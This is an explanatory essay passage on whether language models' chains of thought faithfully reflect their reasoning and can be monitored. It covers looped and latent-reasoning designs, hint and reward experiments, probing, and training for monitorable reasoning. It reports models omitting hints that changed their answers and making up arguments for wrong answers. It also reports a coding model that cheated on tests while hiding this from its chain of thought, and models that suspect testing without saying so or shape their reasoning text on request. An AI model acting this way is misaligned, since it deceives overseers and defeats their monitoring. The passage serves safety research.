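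OpenAI has never published GPT-4's number of layers, so suppose it had 100. Astra could then have up to 200 layers in succession. These could be 200 separate layers, or 20 layers at the start, 40 in a loop that runs four times, and 20 at the end ($20 + 4 \times 40 + 20 = 200$). The looped version would store only 80 layers, but it could take no more successive steps before writing a token than the version with 200 separate layers.

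If that is the right way to count, Astra still has to write out its reasoning on long problems. The looped models Huginn and Ouro can both write out steps, so Kahn's claim that a looped model's only natural language is its final answer isn't true of looping in general.

Critics responded to the report before OpenAI had given any figure for depth. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines, if the report was true. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Pachocki had co-written the 2025 paper that asks developers to report on such matters. (This is the paper by Korbak and colleagues.)

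Several of the experts Kahn spoke to were less worried about Astra than about the example it sets. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of AI, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't. This seems the stronger concern. A developer can raise the number of loops in a model like Huginn after training it, so a modest depth may last only as long as the developer wants. But extra loops take more computation, and it isn't clear that they keep helping in very large models.

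Pachocki's statement also does not make clear whether he was counting the steps for one token or for a whole text. The difference is small for a standard transformer, but it could be very large for a model that shares saved vectors between loops, as Huginn can, or passes its last hidden state to the next position, as Coconut does. A 100-layer model that did this for 10,000 tokens could take a million successive steps through its layers without depending on any words.

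Sheffield and colleagues designed a measure to detect this, opaque serial depth, which is the amount of successive computation a model can do without going through natural language. They find that it clearly separates current kinds of model, even greatly scaled up, from scaled-up versions of designs they call especially concerning. One such design is the full-bandwidth transformer, which writes a word at every step but also feeds its previous hidden state back in. Its chain of thought could look entirely normal. Measuring Astra's opaque serial depth would answer the question better than a comparison with GPT-4 does.

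There is separate evidence that Astra's reasoning is harder to follow. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's report on the model, which found that its chain of thought contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour than earlier models'. This doesn't show that Astra has loops. Pachocki expects monitoring to get harder for reasons that don't depend on architecture.

### What models can do with no written steps

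OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concerns how well an observer can predict a model's relevant behaviour from its chain of thought. The researchers studied two indirect signs that this is getting harder, namely how well a model reasons without writing any steps and how far it can control what its chain of thought contains.

They found that reasoning without written steps improves with some changes in architecture, but also with better pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The usual measure of pretraining is perplexity:

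$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and $N$ is the number of tokens. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. If it improves to one third, its perplexity falls to 3.

It makes sense that the two would go together, because writers skip steps, and a model that predicts their next line well may have to work out what they skipped within a single pass. If so, a model can come to need fewer words just by becoming a better predictor of text, without loops or continuous thoughts.

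OpenAI calls both signs imperfect, and a model that can do without written steps may still write and use them. The researchers nevertheless conclude that chains of thought will become harder to monitor as models grow more capable. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, goes further and argues that improvements in perplexity consistently lead to more ability without written steps. The evidence is a strong correlation, but larger models tend to have both lower perplexity and more layers, so the correlation alone doesn't separate the effect of better prediction from that of greater depth.

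OpenAI has also published its models' perplexities. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then a large improvement starting with GPT-5.3. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens in that time and tested on a small amount of text. If the comparison is right, most of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025 came from training after pretraining, including the training that taught models to use written reasoning. Since then, models may also have been getting better at reasoning without writing it out.

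### Why most reasoning is still in text

Korbak (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, says "we got lucky" that models reason in natural language and not in opaque vectors. This was partly luck, since nobody designed transformers to be readable. But text also has practical advantages, which explain why reasoning models write even though they emerged in a decade when hidden vectors became the standard way to represent meaning.

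One advantage of reasoning in words is that the training material already exists. People have written down a vast number of proofs, calculations and arguments, but none in hidden states. Coconut and Abstract Chain-of-Thought both had to start from solutions in words. When Ramji and colleagues skipped that stage and used only reinforcement learning, the model scored 82.0% in mathematics with abstract tokens, slightly below the 82.4% it scored without this training. Natural language has so far been very useful for teaching models to reason, though they may not need it once they have learned.

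Pretraining also gives models abilities that reinforcement learning can build on. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) describes results from mid-2023 that convinced OpenAI it could scale up reasoning models by unlocking pretrained models' ability to form their own chains of thought. In the usual method, a model writes several solutions, and training makes the tokens in the better ones more likely. A continuous thought isn't chosen from a set of alternatives, so it has no probability for training to raise. Kshirsagar cites two groups, including Ouro's developers, that found no significant gains from reinforcement learning on their latent models. After reinforcement learning, his own chess model made more legal moves but didn't choose the best move more often.

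Training speed matters at least as much. When a model trains on a written solution of 1,000 tokens, every input is known in advance, so the model can process all 1,000 positions in parallel. In Coconut, each thought depends on the result of the previous one, so six thoughts take six sequential passes, plus one more for the answer. A thousand thoughts would take a thousand passes, and the trainer would have to trace errors back through all of them. This is an example of Merrill and Sabharwal's tradeoff, in which the feedback that makes a model more powerful also makes it slower to train.

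Looping avoids much of this problem. Every position in a text can go through the first loop at the same time, then the second, and the model can learn from ordinary text. This may be why a leading commercial model reportedly uses recurrent depth rather than Coconut. But each loop takes computing time, in both training and use. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. *SMELT* (2026), a stricter comparison, held the computing per token, the number of parameters and the memory for saved vectors roughly equal, and estimated a saving of 7% to 18% in training.

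Reasoning in text isn't always cheaper, however. On the set of 500 mathematics problems, Ramji and colleagues' abstract version did nearly as well as written steps with less than a tenth as many tokens, and tokens are much of what a company pays for when a model reasons. Kahn notes that hidden reasoning is also harder for competitors to copy by training their own models on it. A developer could therefore have commercial reasons to move reasoning out of words even if this made the model no better at solving problems.

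## Whether the written steps produce the answer

A model that writes out all its reasoning in English may still get its answer some other way. Suppose the question about the three cups includes a remark that a professor thinks the red cup ends up on the left. The model writes its four arrangements, makes a slip that leaves the red cup on the left, and answers "left". The remark caused the slip, but the text omits it. A model can also write four correct arrangements but not use them, because it tracks the swaps in its hidden states instead. Nothing in that text is false or missing, but the answer doesn't depend on it.

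The omission is clearly a failure of faithfulness, because the text leaves out part of the process that produced the answer. The unused text is harder to classify, because the arrangements describe what the model worked out, but the model didn't use them to work it out. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, call reasoning post-hoc if the model writes it after the conclusion is established. They note that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful, and that reasoning can be unfaithful without being post-hoc.

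The two failures also seem to occur on different questions. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that models gave the same answer with and without a chain of thought mostly when they started with a strong belief about the answer. Unfaithful text was more common when the initial belief was weak.

Monitorability only requires that an observer can use the text to predict the behaviour they care about. If a coding model writes "I'll just make the test pass", a monitor can catch it cheating even if the text leaves out most of what led to the decision. A fully faithful text, on the other hand, could be too long or technical for the monitor to follow. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* proves that a text must carry some information about the output to be monitorable, but this isn't enough, because the monitor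 also has to extract the information and use it well.

### The first tests

Nobody can observe the whole process that produces an answer, so researchers test narrower predictions. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues tested whether models' explanations leave out things that influenced their answers. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions preceded by a few worked examples, and in some prompts they reordered the examples' options so that the right answer was always (A). This pushed the models towards (A) on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

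A model was asked whether it was plausible that the footballer Wayne Rooney "shot from outside the eighteen". When the examples in its prompt were ordinary, it wrote that such shots are part of soccer. When the answer to every example was (A), which meant "implausible" in the Rooney question, it wrote that the phrase probably came from American football or golf. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points when the prompt contained either this pattern or an answer suggested by the user.

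Lanham and colleagues instead tested whether answers depended on the text, by changing the text in several ways:

- They cut the chain of thought off after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. If the answer has stopped changing partway through, the remaining sentences are probably post-hoc.
- They inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there.
- They had a model paraphrase the opening sentences, to check whether the exact wording mattered. Accuracy hardly changed, so there was no sign of a code hidden in the phrasing.

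Cutting the text off often changed the answer on algebra word problems, but hardly ever on easy science questions. Larger models also tended to depend less on what they wrote. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a larger model can more often predict the answer without written steps, which would make its text unnecessary but not deceptive.

Results from inserting mistakes are difficult to interpret. Suppose a model is working out how long a kettle takes to boil, and researchers insert the sentence "Water boils at 50°C at sea level." The model can build on the error or contradict its own text. If it uses 100°C, it gets the right answer, but this counts as evidence that the answer doesn't depend on the text. The model might never have written the inserted sentence, so its response is weak evidence of how it uses its own sentences. Cutting the text short avoids this problem because the model wrote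 everything that remains.

### Hints that models use and don't mention

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested reasoning models for the same omissions. The researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. On average, Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and R1 in 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). In another experiment, they rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that hints pointed to. The models often made up arguments for the wrong answers instead of writing that they had followed the hints.

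Leaving out a hint is different from making up an argument. A doctor might think of a rare disease because a colleague mentioned it at lunch, check the patient's symptoms, find that they fit, and explain her diagnosis by listing them. Her explanation is incomplete, but it is true if she would have dropped the idea had the symptoms not fit. People's explanations nearly always leave out some influences, and it would be odd to call them all false for that reason.

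A model could use a hint in the same way, by considering the suggested option first, finding an argument for it in the question, and basing its answer on that argument. According to Exame, a 2026 paper by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed that a hint can influence the written steps without being mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed for not mentioning the hint counted as faithful on other measures. The 25% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often Claude's reasoning is faithful. It also covers only cases the researchers set out to create, in which the hint changed the answer.

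This defence works only if the argument could have reached a different conclusion. If a doctor would have found fitting symptoms for any disease her colleague named, she has not really explained her diagnosis. The made-up arguments in the reward experiment seem to have this flaw, as does the reasoning about Wayne Rooney. Even when everything a model writes is true, what it omits can matter a great deal to someone monitoring it. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' descriptions of hidden states suggested that Claude often suspected it was being tested but didn't write this down, and anyone predicting its behaviour outside tests needs to know that.

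### Asking the same question in reverse

Hints are artificial, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning in ordinary prompts. They asked 15 leading models and one pretrained model to compare two things, such as the release dates of two films, and then reversed the comparison. If the right answer to one question is yes, the other's is no. They used 4,834 such pairs and collected ten responses to each question.

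In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina isn't, and correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it also answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. In one of those attempts, it argued that "south of" makes little sense for places on different continents. Each argument looks reasonable by itself, but no single standard supports both answers. In other pairs, a model changed the facts, for example by giving the same film two release dates.

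Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general lean towards yes or no on questions of that type. The unfaithful share was 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini, 7.4% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 0.37% for DeepSeek R1. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, it was 0.04%, or two of the 4,834 pairs. The criteria exclude weaker biases, so these figures probably understate the problem. However, some flagged pairs may be due to chance. When the researchers collected more responses from eight of the more faithful models, an average of 76% of the flagged pairs still qualified.

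Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning left out most of the hints that changed its answers, yet the model almost never contradicted itself on reversed questions. These results are compatible because the hint study counts only cases where a hint changed the answer, whereas the reversed questions measure how often a bias arises without a hint. A single rate of unfaithfulness for a model therefore means little without a description of the test.

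The reversed questions also don't prove that the models decided first and argued afterwards. Changing the order of the two places might lead a model to recall different facts, which could then lead to the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues think this is less likely, partly because they found signs of the bias in the models' hidden states before the reasoning began. But an early bias could also influence which facts the model writes down. The answer would then depend on the text, even though the text would omit the reason the model included those facts.

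### How Claude added 36 and 59

For a few simple tasks, researchers can trace what happens inside a model and compare it with the model's explanation. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 without writing any steps, and found two paths running in parallel.

One path estimated the sum by adding roughly 36 and roughly 60, which gave a number near 92. The other path used only the last digits, 6 and 9, whose sum ends in 5. Later layers combined the two results. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, so the model answered 95.

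When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, Claude described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the 1, the 3 and the 5 to get 9. Neither of the paths that Lindsey and colleagues found carries a 1, so this explanation is false, not just incomplete. The model probably learned to explain addition from people's explanations and to do it by predicting the right digits, and nothing in its training required the two to match. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, who gave plausible reasons for choosing a pair of stockings, may have made a similar mistake.

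But Claude wrote this explanation after the answer, so the explanation couldn't have helped produce it. If the model first writes "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1", it can read the 1 when it adds the tens. It doesn't need to do this for two-digit numbers, but writing down each carry would be much more useful for 50-digit numbers, where a carry can affect every later digit. Even then, the model might work out 6 + 9 by an unusual combination of paths. The written carries would pass results from one column to the next without describing how the model added each column.

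### How early the answer is settled

Most chains of thought come before the answer, so they at least have a chance to influence it. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, measured how early two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, settle on an answer. At many points along each chain of thought, they compared three ways of predicting which option the model would finally choose:

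- A probe, which is a small classifier trained on the model's hidden states, predicted the answer from the hidden states so far.
- A forced answer came from stopping the model at that point and making it choose.
- Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and reported which answer the text had reached, if any.

If the probe and the forced answer are right much earlier than the reader, the model has kept writing as if it were undecided. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning.

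On MMLU, the multiple-choice exam that mostly tests recall, both methods predicted the final answer well from the start, while the reader couldn't until later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions that often take several steps, all three methods started much lower and improved gradually. The researchers compared the exams by the difference in slope between the probe's accuracy and the reader's, which is zero when both improve at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, this difference averaged 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it averaged 0.435 and 0.227, so some of its reasoning seems to have been performative even on hard questions.

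Much of the text on easy questions was evidently unnecessary. By stopping a model once the probe was confident, the researchers saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. But a model that settles on an answer early may still use the remaining steps to check it, as a person might work through a sum after seeing the answer at once. Such a check matters if it could change the answer. Backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost only in responses where the probe also recorded a large shift. They therefore seem to reflect real uncertainty, although they didn't consistently appear at the moment of the shift.

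Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, looked for the parts of a chain of thought that affected the answer. They cut each chain at successive points and had the model finish it many times from each one. They called a stretch of text consequential if adding it changed the probability of the original chain's final answer by more than 10 percentage points, with strong statistical support. For GPT-OSS 120B on GPQA-Diamond, only 42% of the chains contained such a stretch. For a smaller version of the model judging ethical dilemmas, 15% did.

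The other chains may still have affected the answer. If 20 stretches each raise the probability by 3 points, together they raise it by 60, but none of them is consequential by this definition. But if the answer's probability starts at 95%, no stretch can raise it by more than 5 points. The text would then be unnecessary for choosing the answer, as on the easy questions in *Reasoning Theater*.

### Tasks too long for a single pass

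A model should rely on its text much more for some tasks than for others, because it has to use the text only when a task needs more successive steps than its layers can perform. Some difficult questions don't need many steps. Recalling an obscure date is hard, for example, but a page written about it would contain few steps that the answer depends on.

The differences between MMLU and GPQA-Diamond, and between easy science and algebra in Lanham and colleagues' tests, fit this prediction. Boppana and colleagues also compared models of different sizes on the same MMLU questions. The probe could predict the full-size DeepSeek-R1's answers early in the text. For a 1.5-billion-parameter version, it started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half. The researchers think this is mainly because larger models know more facts, though larger models usually have more layers too. The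 probe's results were similar for three versions of intermediate size, so the trend isn't smooth.

Wang cites a related result from *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons and colleagues, 2025). A model that needs written steps to carry out a harmful plan has to reveal more of the plan than one that could do it without them.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that harder tasks consistently had lower monitorability. This is surprising if difficulty forces models to use their chains of thought, especially since *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer chains are typically more monitorable. On harder tasks, a model may rely more on its text even though an observer understands less of it. A difficult proof, for example, may depend on every line and still leave out steps that a reader needs.

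*Monitorability as a Free Gift* also gives a reason not to treat monitorability as a measure of how much the answer depends on the reasoning. During reinforcement learning, higher monitorability went with more attention to the question, but often with less attention from the answer to the reasoning. Attention is only a rough guide to what a model depends on. Still, reasoning that closely follows the question could be easy to monitor even if the answer comes mostly from the question itself.

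Monitoring also becomes less reliable if a model can change its reasoning text on request. In early 2026, most models followed instructions about their chain of thought, such as avoiding a certain word, less than 10% of the time, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. By September, GPT-6 Astra followed such instructions 61% of the time in chains of about a thousand tokens, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), as cited in Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*.

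### Text, hidden states or extra computation

To separate what the words contribute from what the extra computation does, Wang turns the disagreement into three hypotheses with different predictions:

- **The text does the work.** Changing what a written step says should change the answer, and the model shouldn't settle on an answer long before the text does.
- **The hidden states do the work.** Changing them should alter the reasoning even when the text stays the same, and the model may settle on an answer before writing it or without writing it at all.
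- **The extra computation does the work.** Anything that gives the model the same amount of additional computation should help about as much, whether it is meaningful text, filler or further attempts.

An experiment can separate these only if it changes one of them at a time and keeps the amount of computation equal. Wang proposes six conditions, which might look like this for the cups:

| Condition | What happens |
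|---|---|
| Baseline | The model writes the arrangements and answers |
| Change to the text | One written line now has the red cup in a different place |
| Control for the text | A change of the same length that has nothing to do with where the cups are |
| Change to the hidden states | A vector for "red cup in the middle" replaces one for "red cup on the left" |
| Control for the hidden states | A comparable change that should have no bearing on the cups |
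| More computation | The model gets extra computation, with no targeted change to the text or hidden states |

Each control rules out an alternative explanation. If altering a line changes the answer but an irrelevant change of the same length doesn't, the line's meaning probably matters. Without that comparison, a changed answer might only show that disturbing hidden states disrupts a model. Researchers should also decide in advance which results would count against their preferred hypothesis, because almost any improvement can later be attributed to extra computation.

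In a related comparison, Wang tested the best method of each kind against the others, using the same amount of computation. Methods that work on hidden states led by 1.9 percentage points on school mathematics. Text-based methods led by 2.3 points on questions that link facts from several documents, where Wang had made the written plan part of the procedure for finding the answer. Search and repeated attempts led by 3.4 points on harder mathematics, and no kind of method was clearly best at programming.

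Wang also damaged the text and the hidden states separately. With damaged text and intact hidden states, models scored 4.9 points higher on school mathematics than with intact text and damaged hidden states, but 1.9 points lower on the questions with a written plan.

Wang takes these results as support for treating hidden states as the main object of study in ordinary tasks. The results are weaker evidence about what carries a result from one step to the next. The leads are small, and the method that raises accuracy most may not be the one a model relies on when it simply writes out its steps. The hypotheses also overlap, because a written word can affect the answer only through hidden states, so damaging those states may destroy a result the model got from the text.

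The most useful comparison is between the altered line and the irrelevant alteration, because it holds the computation equal and tests whether later steps depend on the content of the text. In theory, the outcome should depend on the task, which agrees with Wang's finding that no single explanation fits every case. School mathematics often needs few enough steps for a large model to do much of the computation in its hidden states. If a task makes the written plan part of the procedure, the model has to use the plan, so developers can sometimes ensure that a model uses its written steps by designing the task this way.

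### Training models to write more informative text

Developers can also try to train models to acknowledge what influenced their answers. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) first trained a model to acknowledge the influence of cues in the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. They then used reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers suggested by new cues. The share of cases in which the model acknowledged a cue's influence rose from 8% to 42% after the first stage, and to as much as 94% after the second. After the second stage, 6% of its responses exploited a cue without acknowledging it, compared with 88% for a model that had skipped the first stage.

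This requires researchers to know what sort of influence the model should mention. Anwar and colleagues tried a more general approach, which rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's output. They want to increase the conditional mutual information, $I(O; Z \mid X)$, which measures how much reading the chain of thought $Z$ reduces uncertainty about the output $O$ for someone who already knows the question $X$.

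To estimate it, they have the model write several chains of thought for the same question, each followed by an output. They then calculate how probable each output is after its own chain and after all the chains on average:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{L_i}\,\ln\frac{p_i}{\bar p_i}.$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to an output after the chain that led to it, $\bar p_i$ is that output's average probability across all the chains, and $L_i$ is the output's length in tokens. Suppose the model writes four chains about the cups, and one ends with the answer "middle". If "middle" has a probability of 0.9 after that chain and 0.1 after each of the other three, the average is 0.3, and the reward is $\ln(0.9/0.3) \approx 1.1$. If "middle" has a probability of 0.9 after every chain, the reward is $\ln 1 = 0$.

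The reward can be zero even when the model uses its text. The model may have tracked the cups correctly in all four chains, which should then lead to the same answer. The measure is more useful for long outputs such as computer programs, which can differ in many ways.

The method also concentrates on the least informative chains, so that a model can't raise its average by improving those that are already good. It penalises the model if the outputs that follow a given chain differ too much from those before training. Without that penalty, a model could make its text more informative by inventing a private code, and an observer would learn nothing from it.

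To test this, Anwar and colleagues first trained GPT-OSS 120B to write shorter reasoning, which slightly lowered its monitorability as judged by another model. They then applied the new training, which recovered 56% of that loss on GPQA-Diamond while keeping 80% of the reduction in tokens. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the loss.

They also applied the new training to a small coding model that had learned to cheat by writing programs that passed the tests it could see but failed hidden ones, and to keep this out of its chain of thought. Before the training, it cheated in 86% of cases, and a monitor that read its reasoning caught 1.4% of the cheating. Afterward, it cheated in 27% of cases, and the monitor caught 37% of the cheating, with false alarms on about 4% of honest programs. Without the penalty for changing what follows a given chain, the monitor caught 55% of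 the cheating but raised false alarms on 20% of honest programs.

To find out why the coding model had improved, the researchers had one version write programs from another version's chains of thought. Most of the improvement came from the chains. The original model, which usually cheated, could write correct programs when given the improved version's reasoning, and changing which version wrote the program made little difference. This is good evidence that the text helped to determine the program, at least for a small model on basic programming problems.

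The results are less clear for models that nobody had deliberately made worse. On GPQA-Diamond, the share of GPT-OSS 120B's chains with at least one consequential stretch rose from 42% to 45.5%, well within the margin of error. The chains also grew from about 71 sentences to 115, so there were more places to find such a stretch. In a summary published in December, Bakker and Anwar (2026) report that the training made chains of thought and outputs more consistent with each other in all their settings. They haven't yet tested the training on a stronger model whose reasoning became hard to monitor without anyone intending it.

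## Whether the words mean to the model what they mean to a reader

A model can depend on its text and still use the words differently from the people who read them. In that case, the third condition for a faithful carrier, shared meaning, fails even though the second holds. Symbolic AI had a similar problem because its programmers also used many English words in their programs. Two warnings from that period apply to chains of thought, though not quite in their original form.

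### A program called UNDERSTAND

In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about programmers who gave parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL, which he called "wishful mnemonics". Such a name doesn't change what the program does, but it encourages the programmer and everyone else to assume that the program understands, which the programmer needed to show. In a passage that Quanta Magazine quotes, McDermott recommends calling the program G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone still believes that it implements some part of understanding.

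"Chain of thought" is a wishful mnemonic if people treat the name as evidence that the text is thought. But the words inside the text, such as "wait" or "aha", are there because training made them likely, not because a programmer chose them. A programmer can change UNDERSTAND to G0034 throughout a program and it will run exactly as before. The words of a chain of thought, however, go back into the model as input, and training has shaped the vector for each one, so changing "red" to "G0034" might change the answer. Researchers can therefore turn McDermott's advice into an experiment by changing the words and seeing what the model can still do.

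### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

The other warning comes from the psychologist Stevan Harnad, who asked in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) how symbols could mean anything to a system that connects them only to other symbols. Suppose you had to learn Chinese as a second language using only a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Every word you looked up would lead to more words you didn't know. Harnad thought this would be difficult but perhaps possible, since scholars have deciphered ancient scripts with the help of their own language and their knowledge of the world. He thought it would be impossible to learn Chinese this way as a first language, and that a purely symbolic program is in much the same position.

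His remedy was to connect the most basic symbols to the senses. A person learns to pick out horses by sight, and "horse" gets its meaning from that ability. Descriptions can then combine grounded words to give meaning to new ones.

Harnad didn't count neural networks as symbol systems, and *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that he aimed his argument only at symbolic AI. But a model that has learned only from text looks rather like someone with nothing but the dictionary. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) extends Harnad's argument to any system whose representations are linked to each other by statistical association but not to the world, and concludes that the meaning of its output comes from the people who read it. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues instead that symbols may well get their meaning from other symbols.

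Shared meaning doesn't depend on who is right about this. A model can use "red" for the same cup that a reader would without knowing what red looks like, just as people can rely on a pocket calculator's 7 even though it has no concept of seven apples. A model could also fully meet Harnad's requirement for grounding and still mislead its readers, as two spies who understand every word of their private code can mislead anyone who overhears them.

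Harnad's argument is still a useful warning about readers. People bring their own meanings to a text, so a chain of thought can make sense to them regardless of how the model uses it.

### Traces from the wrong maze

It is hard to say exactly what each step means in ordinary prose, so it is hard to check whether a model uses it that way. A group at Arizona State University led by Subbarao Kambhampati avoided this problem by using traces, or written records of the steps, in which every line has one definite meaning. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid, using traces of A*, a standard search algorithm.

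A* keeps a list of cells it could explore next and gives each cell $n$ a score,

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n).$$

Here $g(n)$ is the number of steps from the start to the cell, and $h(n)$ is the distance still to go, counted in rows and columns as if there were no walls. A cell that takes 4 steps to reach and lies 3 columns and 2 rows from the goal scores $4 + 5 = 9$. A* always explores the cell with the lowest score. The trace has a "create" line for each cell added to the list and a "close" line for each cell explored. This format comes from *Beyond A\** (2024). A program can check every line against these rules.

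The models had about 380 million parameters, a vocabulary of 944 tokens and no earlier training. Each one learned from 500,000 mazes, either with branching corridors or with walls scattered at random. Some models saw a correct A* trace before each path. Others saw a swapped trace, which was a genuine A* search of a different maze, followed by the correct path for the maze in question. One more saw only mazes and paths. Valmeekam and colleagues then tested them on new mazes of the kind they had trained on:

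| Mazes | Training | Correct paths | Valid traces among correct paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridors | Paths only | 10.0% | No traces |
| Corridors | Correct traces | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Corridors | Swapped traces | 83.3% | 0% |
| Scattered walls | Correct traces | 56.2% | 81.1% |
| Scattered walls | Swapped traces | 89.1% | 0% |

The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid search of the maze they were given, yet they did at least as well as the models trained on correct traces, and far better on mazes with scattered walls. Repeating the scattered-wall experiment with different starting weights, or with the traces shuffled differently, gave similar results. In a smaller experiment with corridors, training on a mixture of correct and swapped traces gave worse results than training on either kind alone. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that a consistent pattern in the traces is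 what helps, whether or not it is correct.

A swapped trace contains no information about the maze the model has to solve, so it must help in some other way. It might give the model more positions to compute at, as a row of dots can. The model might also learn from the traces which cells are next to each other, since every trace is a proper search of a similar grid. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

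The models trained on correct traces also sometimes gave a correct path after an invalid trace. These cases made up 2.3% of their correct paths in mazes with corridors and 18.9% in mazes with scattered walls. In a separate test with less training data, this share rose from about 12% on mazes of familiar difficulty to 48% on the hardest ones, where the model found a correct path only 16% of the time. In about 8% of the corridor model's responses across five kinds of test maze, the trace followed all of A*'s rules, but the model then gave a different path from the one it had just found.

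These mismatched paths are good evidence that the model sometimes doesn't use its trace. The invalid traces are weaker evidence, because one bad line makes a trace invalid, and the most common fault was a line that the checking program couldn't parse. If the bad line doesn't affect the answer, the model may still have used the rest of the trace to reach it.

The swapped traces show that text can help a model without meaning anything relevant, but a different model, trained on correct traces, might still use what they mean. To test this, researchers would have to alter a trace while that model is writing it and check whether the path changes to match.

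### The same test on a pretrained model

Valmeekam and colleagues also ran the experiment on Qwen3-8B, a model about twenty times larger that had already been trained on ordinary text. They wrote the traces as English sentences and trained the model on 50,000 corridor mazes. The most informative test used mazes with longer corridors and fewer branches than those in training. On these mazes, the model found 99.3% of paths after training on correct traces, 78.2% after training on paths only, and 76.6% after training on swapped traces. When the model had been trained on correct traces, every correct path followed a valid trace.

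The researchers describe these results as largely consistent with the small models', because training on swapped traces still took the model far above its original 1.3%. But training on paths alone did too. Swapped traces gave no benefit over paths alone, while correct traces added 21 points, as one would expect if the model used the traces for what they mean. On open, cave-like mazes, however, the model did best with no traces (61.5%), worse with correct ones (53.4%) and worst with swapped ones (38.1%). The researchers also acknowledge that Qwen may have seen maze problems before. Still, this experiment is the closest to the models people use, and it gives the least support to the idea that meaning doesn't matter.

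### The argument against calling it thinking

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, draw on the maze experiments to argue that researchers should stop describing this text as reasoning or thinking. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Training usually rewards the final answer and ignores the text before it, so it doesn't require that text to make sense to people.
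2. Irrelevant text can help a model as much as correct text, and right answers can follow invalid text.
3. Models write "aha" and "wait" because people do, so these words aren't evidence of insight.
4. Seeing the text makes people trust an answer more, even when the answer is wrong.
5. So people should check the answer itself, and developers shouldn't try to make the text look more human.

The first premise is widely accepted. Pavel Izmailov, who worked on Anthropic's first reasoning models, told Quanta Magazine that reinforcement learning might lead models to write faithful chains of thought, but that he didn't think it was likely.

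Experiments beyond mazes also support the second premise. In their question-answering experiments with pretrained Llama and Qwen models, Kambhampati and colleagues found that training on incorrect steps gave better answers than training on correct ones. They also found that DeepSeek R1's long, meandering text was the best material for training other models, although people rated it the least interpretable. But these results concern what a model can learn from. A model might learn well from faulty examples and still rely on the meaning of what it writes when it answers a question.

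They argue that the model has no internal state that could suddenly change at an "aha", since the next forward pass differs only by one more token in the text. But what the model computes from its text can change a great deal within a few words. Boppana and colleagues found sudden realisations almost only in responses where the hidden states also shifted substantially.

The evidence for the fourth premise comes from a study in which people saw answers they could not check. Those who also saw the model's reasoning, or a summary of it, were more likely to accept wrong answers. This is a good reason for caution regardless of what the text means to the model.

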